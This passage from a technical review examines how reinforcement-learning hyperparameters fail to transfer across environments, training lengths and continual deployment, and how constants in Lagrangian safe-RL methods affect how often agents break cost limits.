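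The scores also need a common scale, because good settings earn far more reward in some environments than in others. Adkins and colleagues set 0 at the 5th percentile and 1 at the 95th percentile of their results in each environment. The operators of a deployed system can't make this conversion after a change, because they see only the raw reward of one setting and don't know what the others would have earned. If rewards are larger in the new environment, a fall from 1.0 to 0.2 on the common scale could look like an improvement in the logs.

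Adkins and colleagues applied their measure to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to predict reward. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, giving 625 settings. The hyperparameters were the two networks' learning rates, the entropy coefficient, and a constant that controls how the algorithm combines short-range and long-range estimates of reward. The team ran each setting 200 times in each of five simulated environments, in which the agent controls a jointed body such as a hopper or a swimmer. Repeating this for six variants of PPO brought the total to more than 4.3 million runs.

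The variants normalize some quantity inside the algorithm, such as the agent's observations or the advantage, which is the agent's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. Developers do this partly in the hope that one learning rate or entropy coefficient will suit environments with different scales of reward. All three ways of normalizing the advantage raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. In two of them, the sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score, so the score of the best single setting, which equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, must have fallen. A developer who compared algorithms by tuned score could therefore have preferred a variant that did worse than plain PPO when one setting had to serve all five environments. None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity.

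Adkins and colleagues also counted how many of the four hyperparameters an engineer must tune for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Performance levelled off after three for some variants, but for others it kept rising almost in proportion to the number tuned. With those variants, an engineer who adjusted only the learning rate after a change would recover only part of the loss.

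These figures leave out some of the worst results. Adkins and colleagues dropped any setting that made training diverge in more than 10% of runs, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. The measure also depends on the choice of environments, and adding easy ones where every setting does well could make an algorithm look less sensitive. But when Adkins and colleagues left out each of the five environments in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO.

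### Good ranges that barely overlap

A flat curve of score against hyperparameter value is evidence of robustness only in the environment where it was measured. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran four algorithms in six small environments, with 250 runs of every setting in each environment. One was DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action.

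DQN performed similarly across a range of learning rates in Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, three environments that researchers commonly use together. A developer who tested only these might have concluded that DQN needs little tuning. DQN was also insensitive to the learning rate in Puddle World, a navigation task. Yet very few learning rates worked well in both Puddle World and Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Performance can be steady over a wide range of learning rates in each environment even if the two ranges barely overlap, so a developer who saw only the Cartpole results could not have known how few good learning rates would carry over to Puddle World.

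Patterson and colleagues then chose, for each algorithm, the single setting with the best average score across all six environments, and compared it with tuning separately for each environment. The drop in performance varied widely and reached almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepQ, which differs from DQN only in how it penalizes errors, looked reliable when tuned separately, but with one setting for all six environments it did worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The setting with the best average did well in the other four environments at the expense of these two.

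Researchers often tune on a few environments and report results on many. One early proposal for Atari was to tune on five of 57 games. Patterson and colleagues simulated this practice 10,000 times with their stored runs, each time choosing settings on two random environments and testing them on all six. For DQN, settings chosen on other environments were likely to do worse than random actions in Lunar Lander. When the choice was based on only three runs per setting, the 95% interval for DQN's Lunar Lander score ran from 0.05 to 0.98, nearly the whole scale, so tuning on two other environments gave almost no information about performance there.

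Average scores can also hide how often a setting fails. With default values in Cartpole, about 70% of DQN's runs scored around 20 points and about 30% scored around 250. The mean was close to 90, but almost no runs scored near that. In a comparison of four learning rates, 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) had the highest mean score, but 2⁻⁷ (about 0.008) was best for avoiding catastrophic failures. Developers usually select by the mean, so they would have chosen 2⁻⁹.

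The right amount of exploration also differed between environments. In a second experiment, Patterson and colleagues tested DDPG, an algorithm that explores by adding random noise to its actions, on 28 simulated control tasks. They noticed that noise with a standard deviation above 0.1 was rarely a good choice, and that on several tasks DDPG often needed less than 0.1 to do better than random.

### More data can also change the best setting

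Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined 12 hyperparameters in about 108,000 training runs on 26 Atari games. They used two related agents and two amounts of experience, 100,000 actions and 10 million actions (40 million game frames, with one action every four frames).

The experiments measured whether the values of a hyperparameter keep the same order from best to worst when conditions change. The score is the difference between each value's highest and lowest rank, divided by the largest possible difference and averaged over the values. A score of 0 means the order never changes. If three values reverse their order, the best and worst each move by the maximum and the middle one stays in place, so the score is 0.67. Values whose results overlap share an averaged rank, which keeps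 small chance differences from counting as changes of order.

The best settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with every score below 0.5, but they did not carry over between games. For batch size, the number of stored experiences the agent learns from at each update, the ranking of values in Kangaroo could be the reverse of the ranking in Gopher. Because the measure uses ranks, it shows that a different value would have been better but not how much more reward it would have earned.

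Most of the settings that were best for training on 100,000 actions were no longer best for training on 40 million frames of the same games. The epsilon in Adam, a standard method for updating network weights, was among the hyperparameters that most needed retuning. Few developers would think to check this constant, which exists mainly to prevent numerical errors and is unrelated to the exploration rate, also called epsilon.

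An earlier comparison shows the same problem. The algorithm Rainbow held the best results on long Atari runs, but a newer method, SiMPLe, beat it when both were limited to 100,000 actions. Another group then retuned Rainbow for short runs, and the same algorithm beat SiMPLe. The retuned version updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, and each update used the rewards of the next ten steps instead of the next three.

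This matters for systems that keep learning after release, because their experience grows even when the world stays the same. But the evidence is indirect, since Obando-Ceron and colleagues chose settings for agents trained from scratch in each condition. A deployed agent would reach 10 million actions having already learned from its first 100,000.

### Default settings drawn from many environments

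Settings carry over to some extent if developers draw them from enough environments. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports on 162,864 policies trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets from simulated robots, navigation tasks and Atari games. The algorithms learned offline, from fixed records of behavior, without acting in the environment. The researchers tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

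They held back 25 environments and compared three ways of choosing settings for six of the algorithms. On their scale, 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the score of the policy that produced the data. The numbers are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Source of the setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Defaults from a software library | 0.47 |
| Defaults drawn from other environments | 0.70 |
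| Full tuning in the target environment | 0.93 |

Omi and colleagues constructed the middle option by pooling the best 10% of runs from each of the other environments and taking the median value of each hyperparameter. This recovered half of the benefit of full tuning without any trials in the target environment. The method needs finished searches from many environments, so a developer who has tuned in only one can't use it. The remaining gap of 0.23 is the average loss from not tuning in the environment where the policy will run.

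Omi and colleagues also checked each hyperparameter value separately. Depending on the algorithm, 61% to 83% of the transferred values fell within the range typical of good runs in an environment the method had not seen. For the library's defaults, the figure was 33% to 63%, no better overall than for values drawn at random from the search range. When an algorithm has many hyperparameters, some of the transferred values may still fall outside the right range. If each of five values had a 75% chance of falling within it, independently of the others, all five would do so only 24% of the time.

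The hyperparameter that mattered most also changed between environments. On Atari, it was the learning rate for every algorithm, but on the robot and navigation datasets it varied. For ACT, an algorithm that imitates demonstrations by predicting short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the length of the sequences mattered more on a kitchen task, a door task, a maze and two humanoid datasets. An engineer who watches the hyperparameter that mattered most in the old environment could therefore be watching the wrong one in the new environment. Omi and colleagues ranked the hyperparameters by how steadily the score rose or fell as each value increased, so their ranking may miss a hyperparameter whose best value lies in the middle of its range.

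### The share of settings that come close to the best

You can't tell from a tuned score how many other settings would have done nearly as well. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, measured this for four offline methods that learn to reach goals. They tried 64 combinations of learning rate and temperature for each method and task, ran each combination five times, and counted those that reached at least 90% of the method's best success rate.

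Their temperature, α, has the opposite effect to τ in the softmax rule. Each method learns by imitating recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(α × advantage) up to a maximum, so a higher α concentrates the weight on the actions with the highest estimated advantage. An engineer who applied advice to "lower the temperature" under the wrong convention would move the system in the wrong direction.

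The table shows the share of near-best settings, with the method's best success rate in brackets. The agent steers a four-legged robot in the two mazes and handles objects with a robot arm in Cube and Scene.

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Cube | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 66% (0.83) | 17% (0.54) | 8% (0.28) | 3% (0.19) |
| QRL | 59% (0.84) | 23% (0.55) | 2% (0.18) | 8% (0.22) |
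| GCIVL | 3% (0.74) | 2% (0.17) | 56% (0.91) | 41% (0.73) |
| GCIQL | 3% (0.70) | 14% (0.24) | 28% (0.77) | 47% (0.87) |

In the medium maze, the methods' best success rates range only from 0.70 to 0.84, but their shares of near-best settings range from 3% (two of 64 combinations) to 66%. The order of the methods reverses on the robot-arm tasks, and no method is robust in general. A developer who chose CRL because it was easy to tune in the medium maze would find it hard to tune on Cube. Even moving to a larger maze cut CRL's share from 66% to 17%.

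A large share is useful only if the best result is good. CRL's best success rate on Scene was 0.19, so a setting with a success rate close to that would still fail most of the time. The shares also depend on the range searched, which here covered learning rates from one millionth to one hundredth. A narrower range around sensible values would have produced higher shares for every method.

A large share of near-best settings also doesn't guarantee that the same settings will work in two environments. If 66% of settings are near-best in one environment and 17% in another, the two groups may not overlap at all. Overlap is certain only when the two shares add up to more than 100%, and no method in the table reaches that total for any pair of tasks. The closest is GCIVL, whose shares for Cube and Scene add up to 97%.

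### When a frozen policy moves to a different simulator

In all of these experiments, a new agent trains in each environment. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) instead describes policies trained in one physics simulator and run in another. The task stayed the same, but the two simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, calculate physics differently. The analysis estimates how much each hyperparameter contributed to the performance gap between them.

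For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the learning rate and the discount factor (which sets how much the agent values later rewards) had large effects on the gap, often with U-shaped curves. For InvertedPendulum, a simpler balancing task, most values gave similar results. The patterns were much the same in both directions of transfer. The learning rate can therefore affect how well a policy performs after a shift, even if the policy is not trained further after release.

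### Smooth curves and cheap tuning

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu are more optimistic in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023). They varied up to 11 hyperparameters for three common algorithms and found that performance usually declined gradually as a value moved away from the best one. In the two environments where they looked for complicated interactions between hyperparameters, they found almost none. They concluded that automated search should work about as well in reinforcement learning as in other fields.

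Their results support this for the number of runs tuning requires. Automated methods with a budget of ten full training runs matched or beat the best single runs from sweeps of 125. Eimer and colleagues also compared automated search with hand-tuned settings that had taken 810 runs to find, using three games from Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated video games. The best search method ranked slightly ahead of the hand-tuned settings, by the same margin with 16 runs as with 64. Omi and colleagues found that 25 to 50 trials achieved most of the gain on their robot and navigation datasets.

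A good range can be narrow even when performance declines gradually. The worst value Eimer and colleagues tried came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 comparisons. Smooth curves also make monitoring harder. If the best value drifts slowly with the environment, performance will probably decline slowly too, and normal variation hides a slow decline.

Some settings that the automated methods found did not carry over even to new random seeds in the same environment. On Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part arm, one method found settings with an average penalty of 71 during tuning but 341 on new seeds. With plain random search, the penalty rose less, from 78 to 137. Performance can therefore drop sharply because of the tuning alone, even when the task stays the same.

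Eimer and colleagues also write that the hyperparameters software libraries provide "typically do not transfer well to other environments or algorithms". They differ from the more pessimistic researchers on how hard it is to find new settings, but both groups expect old ones to carry over poorly. A developer who knows that the environment has changed and has an accurate simulator of the new one can easily do ten training runs. Without a simulator, each run has to take place in the real system. Luo and colleagues tested their cooling controller in real buildings for three months at a time, and ten trials of that length would take two and a half years.

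### Separate environments and total reward

This section compares separate environments, which differ more than a single building does from one year to the next. Cartpole and Puddle World have different goals and physics, so their lack of shared learning rates may exaggerate the effect of a modest shift. The larger maze and the second simulator are closer to such a shift, and settings mattered there too. The comparisons may also understate the effect, because agents trained afresh don't carry over learned behavior and data from old conditions, as an agent does when its world changes while it is running.

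All these studies also score agents by reward or task success, which can hide differences in safety. For Cliff World, the textbook grid with the cliff, Patterson and colleagues report only the total reward, so readers can't tell how often each agent fell.

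## Experiments that change the environment after tuning

A deployed agent that keeps learning gets only one run, which may last far longer than any trial its developers could carry out. Researchers in continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that never stop learning, usually tune by running every candidate setting for the agent's whole life, which is possible only in a simulator. In the position paper *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) imitated deployment by tuning on a small part of the agent's life, then fixing the hyperparameters and letting the agent run on.

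### Tuning on the start of a long run

An earlier version of the paper, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the protocol and the individual experiments. For a run of n steps, the experimenters try every hyperparameter setting for k% of the steps and keep the best one. They then run new agents with that setting for all n steps. The agents keep learning throughout, but the setting stays fixed.

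| Task | Full run (steps) | Tuning window (steps) | Changes in the window | Changes after the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 10 million | 100,000 | 10 swaps of two inputs | about 990 more swaps |
| Cart-pole | 10 million | 100,000 | none | none |
| Jelly Bean World | 1.5 million | 300,000 | one reversal of rewards | further reversals of the same rewards |
| Quadruped | 1 million | 20,000 | none | walking task becomes running task |

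In Catch, the agent moves a paddle under falling objects, and every 10,000 steps the experimenters swap two entries in what the agent sees. Cart-pole is the pole-balancing task, except that the run continues after the pole falls. Jelly Bean World is an endless grid of colored items, some of which switch between rewards of −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. The experimenters used DQN agents for these three tasks. For the fourth, in which a simulated four-legged robot first walks and then runs, they used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous movements.

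The short window favored settings that learn fast. In Catch, tuning on 1% of the run selected a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for tuning on the whole run. In Cart-pole, the selected exploration rates were 0.01 and 0.1, respectively. A random action lowers reward immediately, but the information it provides raises reward only later, so a short trial misses some of the benefit. A high learning rate gets a new network to a reasonable policy sooner, and a short trial ends before any damage from later updates.

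Agents with these settings did well early, but then their performance fell sharply. In Jelly Bean World, they started ahead of agents with default settings but did worse over the whole run. On the quadruped, the tuned agent learned to walk faster than one with default settings, but its performance then dropped and it learned almost nothing about running. Anyone choosing settings from a pilot at the start of deployment would therefore have chosen the wrong ones. If a cooling controller like the one Luo and colleagues tested ran for 25 years, a three-month trial would cover 1% of its life.

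The Catch results suggest that the higher learning rate is the more likely cause of the collapse, though no experiment changed it alone. Mesbahi and colleagues selected settings by average performance over the window, by performance in its last tenth, and by performance of the worst run. All three methods led to a higher learning rate than lifetime tuning did. The setting selected on the last tenth differed from the lifetime-tuned one only in having a learning rate ten times higher and an exploration rate ten times lower. The setting selected on the worst run kept the exploration rate at 0.1, and its agents did better but still collapsed, so a low exploration rate can't fully explain the failure. The search tested learning rates only in steps of ten, so the best values for the two horizons may differ by less than a factor of ten.

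### Short trials and changed worlds

Only the quadruped experiment can show that settings fail when the world changes, because only it introduces a new task. In the other three tasks, the developers' mistake was to judge a long run by its beginning. Cart-pole never changed. The tuning window in Catch already contained ten swaps, and the later ones were of the same kind. Jelly Bean World alternated between two sets of rewards, and the agents met both during tuning.

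Mesbahi and colleagues also varied the length of the window from 1% to 100% of the run in Catch and Cart-pole, and performance improved as the window grew. Cart-pole's environment doesn't change, so a longer window can't have helped there by including more changes. An alarm designed to detect changes in the environment would correctly have stayed silent in Cart-pole, even though the agent failed.

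The quadruped experiment combines a new task with a very short trial, so it can't separate their effects. Its search also left out some default values. The default replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns, holds a million steps, but the largest buffer in the search held 10,000. A wider search would not have helped much, because neither a buffer of 100,000 steps nor one of a million would fill up in a 20,000-step trial, so the two would behave identically.

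Two further runs would help separate the causes. One would start a new agent on the running task with the same settings, and the other would keep the original agent walking for the full million steps. If the new agent learned to run, the settings would suit the new task, and the damage must have come from the 500,000 steps of walking. If the walking agent also declined, the drop could be explained without the change of task.

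In the 2025 version, Mesbahi and colleagues also found that all the algorithms succeeded equally when they tuned over the whole lifetime, but that recent algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when they limited tuning. Lifetime tuning can find settings that make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, so a published comparison that relies on it gives little information about how the algorithm would perform without it.

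### Networks that stop being able to learn

A neural network can deteriorate while its environment stays the same. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that networks trained by standard methods gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new, as tasks keep changing. Eventually they learn no better than a shallow network, which has few layers. The researchers demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and on reinforcement learning problems. The loss appeared across many variations of the network and the learning algorithm, so it isn't the result of one badly chosen hyperparameter value.

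One cause is that some units in the network stop responding to their input. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. If an update changes a unit's weights so much that its input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights, is then also zero, so ordinary training can't revive it. A higher learning rate makes such large updates more likely.

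Another cause is the growth of the weights. A change of 0.001 is 1% of a weight of 0.1 but only 0.1% of a weight of 1, so the same learning rate has less effect on a network whose weights have grown. The effective learning rate can therefore decline unintentionally while the set rate stays fixed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that preventing an excessive decline reduces the loss of plasticity, and that raising the effective rate again can restore much of the learning seen early in training. This doesn't contradict the Catch result, where the higher learning rate was probably harmful, because a suitable rate depends on the state of the network as well as on the task.

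The constants of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, matter as well. Adam, the optimizer in most of these experiments, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the weight by about

α × m / √v.

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly m and v forget. Suppose that gradients have been close to zero since the agent mastered its task, and that a change makes a weight's gradient jump to a constant value. With the usual β₁ = 0.9, the size of the change after t further updates is

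α (1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − β₂ᵗ).

With the standard β₂ of 0.999, the update size peaks at about 6.6 times α after 12 updates, because v still mostly reflects the quiet period. With β₂ = 0.9, it never exceeds α. The standard constants can therefore produce very large updates just after a change, even when the learning rate has not changed. Lowering β₂ is not enough, though. Tuning on the quadruped's walking task picked 0.9, and the agent still learned almost nothing about running. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) deliberately used Adam as a stress test because of its reputation.

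Loss of plasticity can't by itself explain the collapse in Cart-pole. An agent that had learned to balance the pole and then became unable to learn would have kept balancing it. Something must first have damaged what the agent knew. Overly large updates or a replay buffer that no longer contained any falls could have done this. A loss of plasticity would then have kept the agent from recovering.

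This kind of damage is also hard to see in advance, because a network that can no longer learn may earn as much reward as one that can while conditions are stable. The difference appears in the logs only after the next change.

### Modifications that helped in some tasks

Mesbahi and colleagues tested several modifications intended to preserve plasticity, again with limited tuning. One penalizes large weights during training, and another penalizes weights far from their random starting values, from which networks learn quickly. CReLU replaces each ReLU unit with a pair, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so that one of the two is active unless the input is exactly zero. Layer normalization rescales the signals within each layer. PT-DQN splits the agent's estimates between a slow network that stores lasting knowledge and a fast one that the algorithm periodically resets.

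| Modification | Catch | Cart-pole | Jelly Bean World | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | helped | slowed the decline | helped | not sufficient |
| Penalty on distance from starting weights | helped | slowed the decline | helped most | made things worse |
| CReLU | helped | helped under one selection rule | collapsed after the third reversal | helped most on its own |
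| Layer normalization | failed under two selection rules | helped under every rule | sometimes worse than no modification | – |
| PT-DQN | helped | helped under two rules | helped | – |

Most modifications improved on the unmodified agent, but none was reliable in every environment. Layer normalization was the most dependable choice in Cart-pole but a poor one in Jelly Bean World. The penalty on distance from the starting weights was the best choice in Jelly Bean World but harmed performance on the quadruped. The choice of modification may therefore also fail to transfer to a new environment, and each penalty adds another hyperparameter, its strength. In Jelly Bean World, CReLU did better when the tuning window grew from 1% to 20% of the run, while layer normalization did worse.

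On the quadruped, the best result came from combining CReLU with weight normalization, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. Weight normalization alone was the least effective modification after the switch to running. The short trial had picked a learning rate about three times the default. Mesbahi and colleagues suggest that the combination worked because normalization lets a network tolerate higher rates, which would mean that normalization made up for a bad setting.

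Later methods act more directly on the size of the updates. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, link plasticity loss to the changes that each batch of training data causes in the network's outputs. Reducing these changes also adjusts the step size during training. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, try to keep each layer from greatly stretching or shrinking the signals that pass through it. Their optimizer, AdamO, applies this correction separately from the ordinary gradient update. Their methods matched or beat existing ones on benchmarks designed to cause plasticity loss.

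Success on such benchmarks is limited evidence that an agent will work in deployment. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Forager* that most experiments in the field study loss of plasticity in one-off setups with some hidden change added. Real environments may change in other ways, and agents may fail in them for reasons other than loss of plasticity.

### Carrying over settings and learning again

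*No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that appears to be the opposite. Its method chooses hyperparameters for a learning agent from the logs of an existing controller, without trials on the real system. The method builds a rough simulator that replays recorded transitions from similar situations, and the agent learns there under each candidate setting. The best setting is then deployed with a new agent that learns from the start.

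In one experiment, Wang and colleagues doubled the length and mass of the first part of the Acrobot arm between logging and deployment. Their agent kept its old hyperparameters and learned again in the changed environment. Over 30 repetitions, it did better than three fixed policies: one learned in the original Acrobot, one learned in the rough simulator, and one computed directly from the logs.

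Wang and colleagues compared learning with not learning, while Mesbahi and colleagues compared different settings for agents that all keep learning. Old settings can be better than not learning and still be worse than other settings. In the drifting-average example from the mathematical analysis, the outdated learning rate left an error of 0.51, when 0.105 was possible. If the estimate had stopped updating when the drift sped up, its error would have passed 0.51 after about 50 steps and kept growing. The Acrobot experiment has no agent tuned for the changed arm, so we can't tell from it how much performance was lost by keeping the old settings.

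The experiments also differ in length and in the kind of learner. Wang and colleagues evaluated settings over 15,000 steps in the original Acrobot, while the Catch and Cart-pole runs lasted 10 million steps. Their agent used a linear method on fixed features, so it had no hidden units that could go dead. They also chose to tune hyperparameters whose effects they expected to fade with further learning, such as the initial weights and the temperature. The temperature fits that description less well because it affects every choice for as long as the agent runs.

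A theorem in the same paper shows how the length of the run enters. It limits how much total reward an agent can lose if its developers choose the setting in an inaccurate model of the environment. The proof applies equally well if the "model" is the old environment and the agent runs in the new one. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and r and are the same in both environments, and that for every action the probabilities of the next state differ by at most d in total. Leaving aside the error from a limited number of test runs,

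loss ≤ d r T²

over T steps. An agent can't earn more than rT in total, so the limit is informative only if d is below 1/T. That is about 0.00007 for 15,000 steps and one in ten million for 10 million steps. Wang and colleagues call the result a sanity check and expect that better limits exist. Doubling part of the arm almost certainly breaks the condition, yet relearning with the old settings still worked. The theorem therefore offers no assurance for long deployments, but it doesn't predict failure either.

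Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested old settings on new data more directly, outside reinforcement learning. They studied classifiers that must learn new categories over time. They tuned each method on one dataset, then applied the same settings to a different dataset with the same number of tasks. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their published performance. Part of that shortfall may be because tuning and testing on the same data usually overestimates performance.

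The Acrobot result supports the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin et al., 2026), which urges developers to let agents keep learning after deployment instead of training them once and freezing them. But developers still have to choose hyperparameters for an agent that keeps learning, and the agent may behave badly while it relearns.

Old logs don't always help in choosing hyperparameters. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Cartpole, logs from a near-optimal controller contained almost no falls. The pole never dropped in the simulator built from them, so most settings looked excellent, and the method picked poor ones. Logs from a controller half as good had the same problem. Random actions produced plenty of falls and led to a somewhat better choice of settings, but those logs contained no examples of balancing the pole for long.

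## Experiments that count safety violations

The experiments in the last two sections scored agents mainly by reward or task success. An agent with outdated settings might earn less reward without harming anyone, or earn as much as before while breaking a safety rule more often. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate measure of safety, such as the score hidden from the agent in the 2017 gridworlds of Leike and colleagues. Constrained reinforcement learning, a common approach today, instead gives the learning algorithm data on violations.

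### A penalty with its own settings

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers attach a cost to each unsafe event, such as a collision, and set a limit on the average total cost per episode. The agent should earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Lagrangian methods turn this into a single objective by subtracting a penalty:

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit).

The weight λ (lambda), called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Designers can fix it, but many algorithms adapt it. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of documentation for a software library, gives the usual update:

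λ ← λ + η × (average cost − limit), or 0 if the result is negative.

The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price. The update still needs its own hyperparameters: a starting value, a learning rate η and often a cap. OmniSafe warns that a large starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, and that small ones can lead to violations.

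The right learning rate η depends on how strongly cost responds to the penalty λ in a given environment. Suppose that raising λ by 1 lowers the average cost by k, and that the policy adjusts fully between updates. Each update then multiplies the gap between cost and limit by 1 − ηk. If ηk is 0.1, the agent removes 90% of an excess in about 22 updates. If the environment changes so that cost responds only a tenth as strongly, the same correction takes about 230 updates, and the total excess cost is ten times larger. If cost instead responds 15 times as strongly, ηk is 1.5, and every update overshoots, so the agent swings between breaking the limit and being too cautious. If ηk is above 2, the swings grow until λ reaches zero or its cap.

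Real policies adjust more slowly than this, which makes overshooting more likely. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to such swings. They used PID control, which adds terms that respond to the current size of the excess and to how fast the cost is rising, but also adds constants to tune. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* treats the speed of adaptation as something to limit for safety.

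Published learning rates for the multiplier differ widely. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of test tasks, lists 0.035 for several algorithms and 0.78 for another. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) used 0.00001 and advised keeping the multiplier's learning rate far below the policy's. In the *Safety-Gymnasium* settings, the multiplier's rate is more than 100 times the policy's. The algorithms may update their multipliers at very different intervals, which would explain part of the difference, but an engineer who copied the rate from one algorithm to another could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

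How fast λ rises also depends on the optimizer. The settings with a 0.035 learning rate use Adam, so a steady excess raises λ by about 0.035 per update whether the agent is 25 or 250 over the limit. Starting from 0.001, the value in the example code of SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, λ would take about 29 updates to reach 1.

The effect of a fixed multiplier also depends on the units of reward, as a temperature's does. If rewards double and λ stays the same, safety has half as much weight relative to reward. The reward in the logs would rise, so only an operator who also watched the cost would notice.

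### How violations depend on the penalty's constants

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) tested the cap directly in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, O3SRL, learns from fixed records of behavior. During training it uses Exp3, the bandit algorithm from the mathematical analysis, to switch among five candidate multipliers between zero and the cap. They trained agents with caps of 2, 5 and 10 on eight simulated tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot has to run or circle within limits on speed or position.

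With a cap of 2, average cost exceeded the budget in the five tasks below. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost as a multiple of the budget, so a cost above 1 exceeds the budget.

| Task | Cap 2 | Cap 5 | Cap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, circling | 0.79 / 13.32 | 0.49 / 0.23 | 0.37 / 0.00 |
| Car, circling | 0.75 / 8.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| Ball, circling | 0.82 / 7.20 | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.01 |
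| Drone, running | 0.43 / 1.93 | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.38 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 0.34 / 1.16 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.27 |

The cap of 2 gave the highest reward in all eight tasks, so a developer who tuned the cap on reward alone would have chosen it, and the agent would have broken its limit in five of them. This is the clearest evidence in this section that a badly chosen constant can cause harm while reward looks good.

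The averages also hide some failures. The table is based on three training runs per setting, and for the running drone the reported spread is so large that two runs must have had almost no cost. The third run's cost must then have been about twice the budget with a cap of 5 and 1.14 times the budget with a cap of 10, even though both averages count as safe.

The change from unsafe to safe can also be abrupt. When Chemingui and colleagues held the multiplier fixed for the circling drone, the third-smallest of their five values produced a cost 2.47 times the budget, while the next value up produced none. A small change in the environment could move the boundary between unsafe and safe values past the chosen one. The experiment didn't test this, because the tasks and their data stayed the same.

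In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied how the best multiplier, λ, varies between tasks. They used PPO on four navigation tasks with hazards and four tasks in which a walking or running robot has to obey a speed limit, training agents on each task with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10. They rescaled the training signal so that reward and cost had equal weight at λ = 1, which removed the effect of the units of reward. The multiplier at which the cost met the cost limit still depended on the task and on how strict that limit was.

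They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the ordinary update and with PID control, using two cost limits per task. Average cost exceeded the limit in 18 of the 48 combinations of method, task and limit. The fixed multiplier and PID control each exceeded it in seven of 16 cases, and the ordinary update in four of 16. Many of these costs were only slightly over, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25. No method was best in every case, and the best one often changed when only the limit changed.

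PID control exceeded the cost limit by one of the larger margins in a task where a robot has to reach a series of goals. The limit was 10, and PID control earned a reward of 22.3 at a cost of 27.5, almost three times the limit. The ordinary update earned 6.6 at a cost of 9.1. A comparison based only on reward would have favored the agent that exceeded the limit.

The constants may explain this result. Spoor and colleagues set the coefficient of the PID term that accumulates past excesses to 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in *Safety-Gymnasium*. By their formula, an excess of 17.5 would take about 570 updates to raise λ by 1 through this term, which is a third of the training run at one update per 20,000 steps. The ordinary update rule would take two updates. They tested only one PID configuration, which they name as a limitation, so their results aren't strong evidence against PID control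 in general.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) introduces a method of the same name, which adds a correction as soon as the agent exceeds its limit so that safety depends less on how fast the multiplier moves. The experiments compared CSPO with PPO-Lag, which is PPO with the ordinary multiplier update, at four starting values and four learning rates for the multiplier.

With PPO-Lag, high starting values often made the agent too cautious, and low ones could lead to long periods of violation. Its costs also varied more with the learning rate than CSPO's did. CSPO reached similar final results from starting values between 0.001 and 0.05, but at 0.1 it also became too cautious and left much of its safety budget unused. Belouadah and colleagues show these comparisons only as training curves, so the size of CSPO's advantage is hard to judge.

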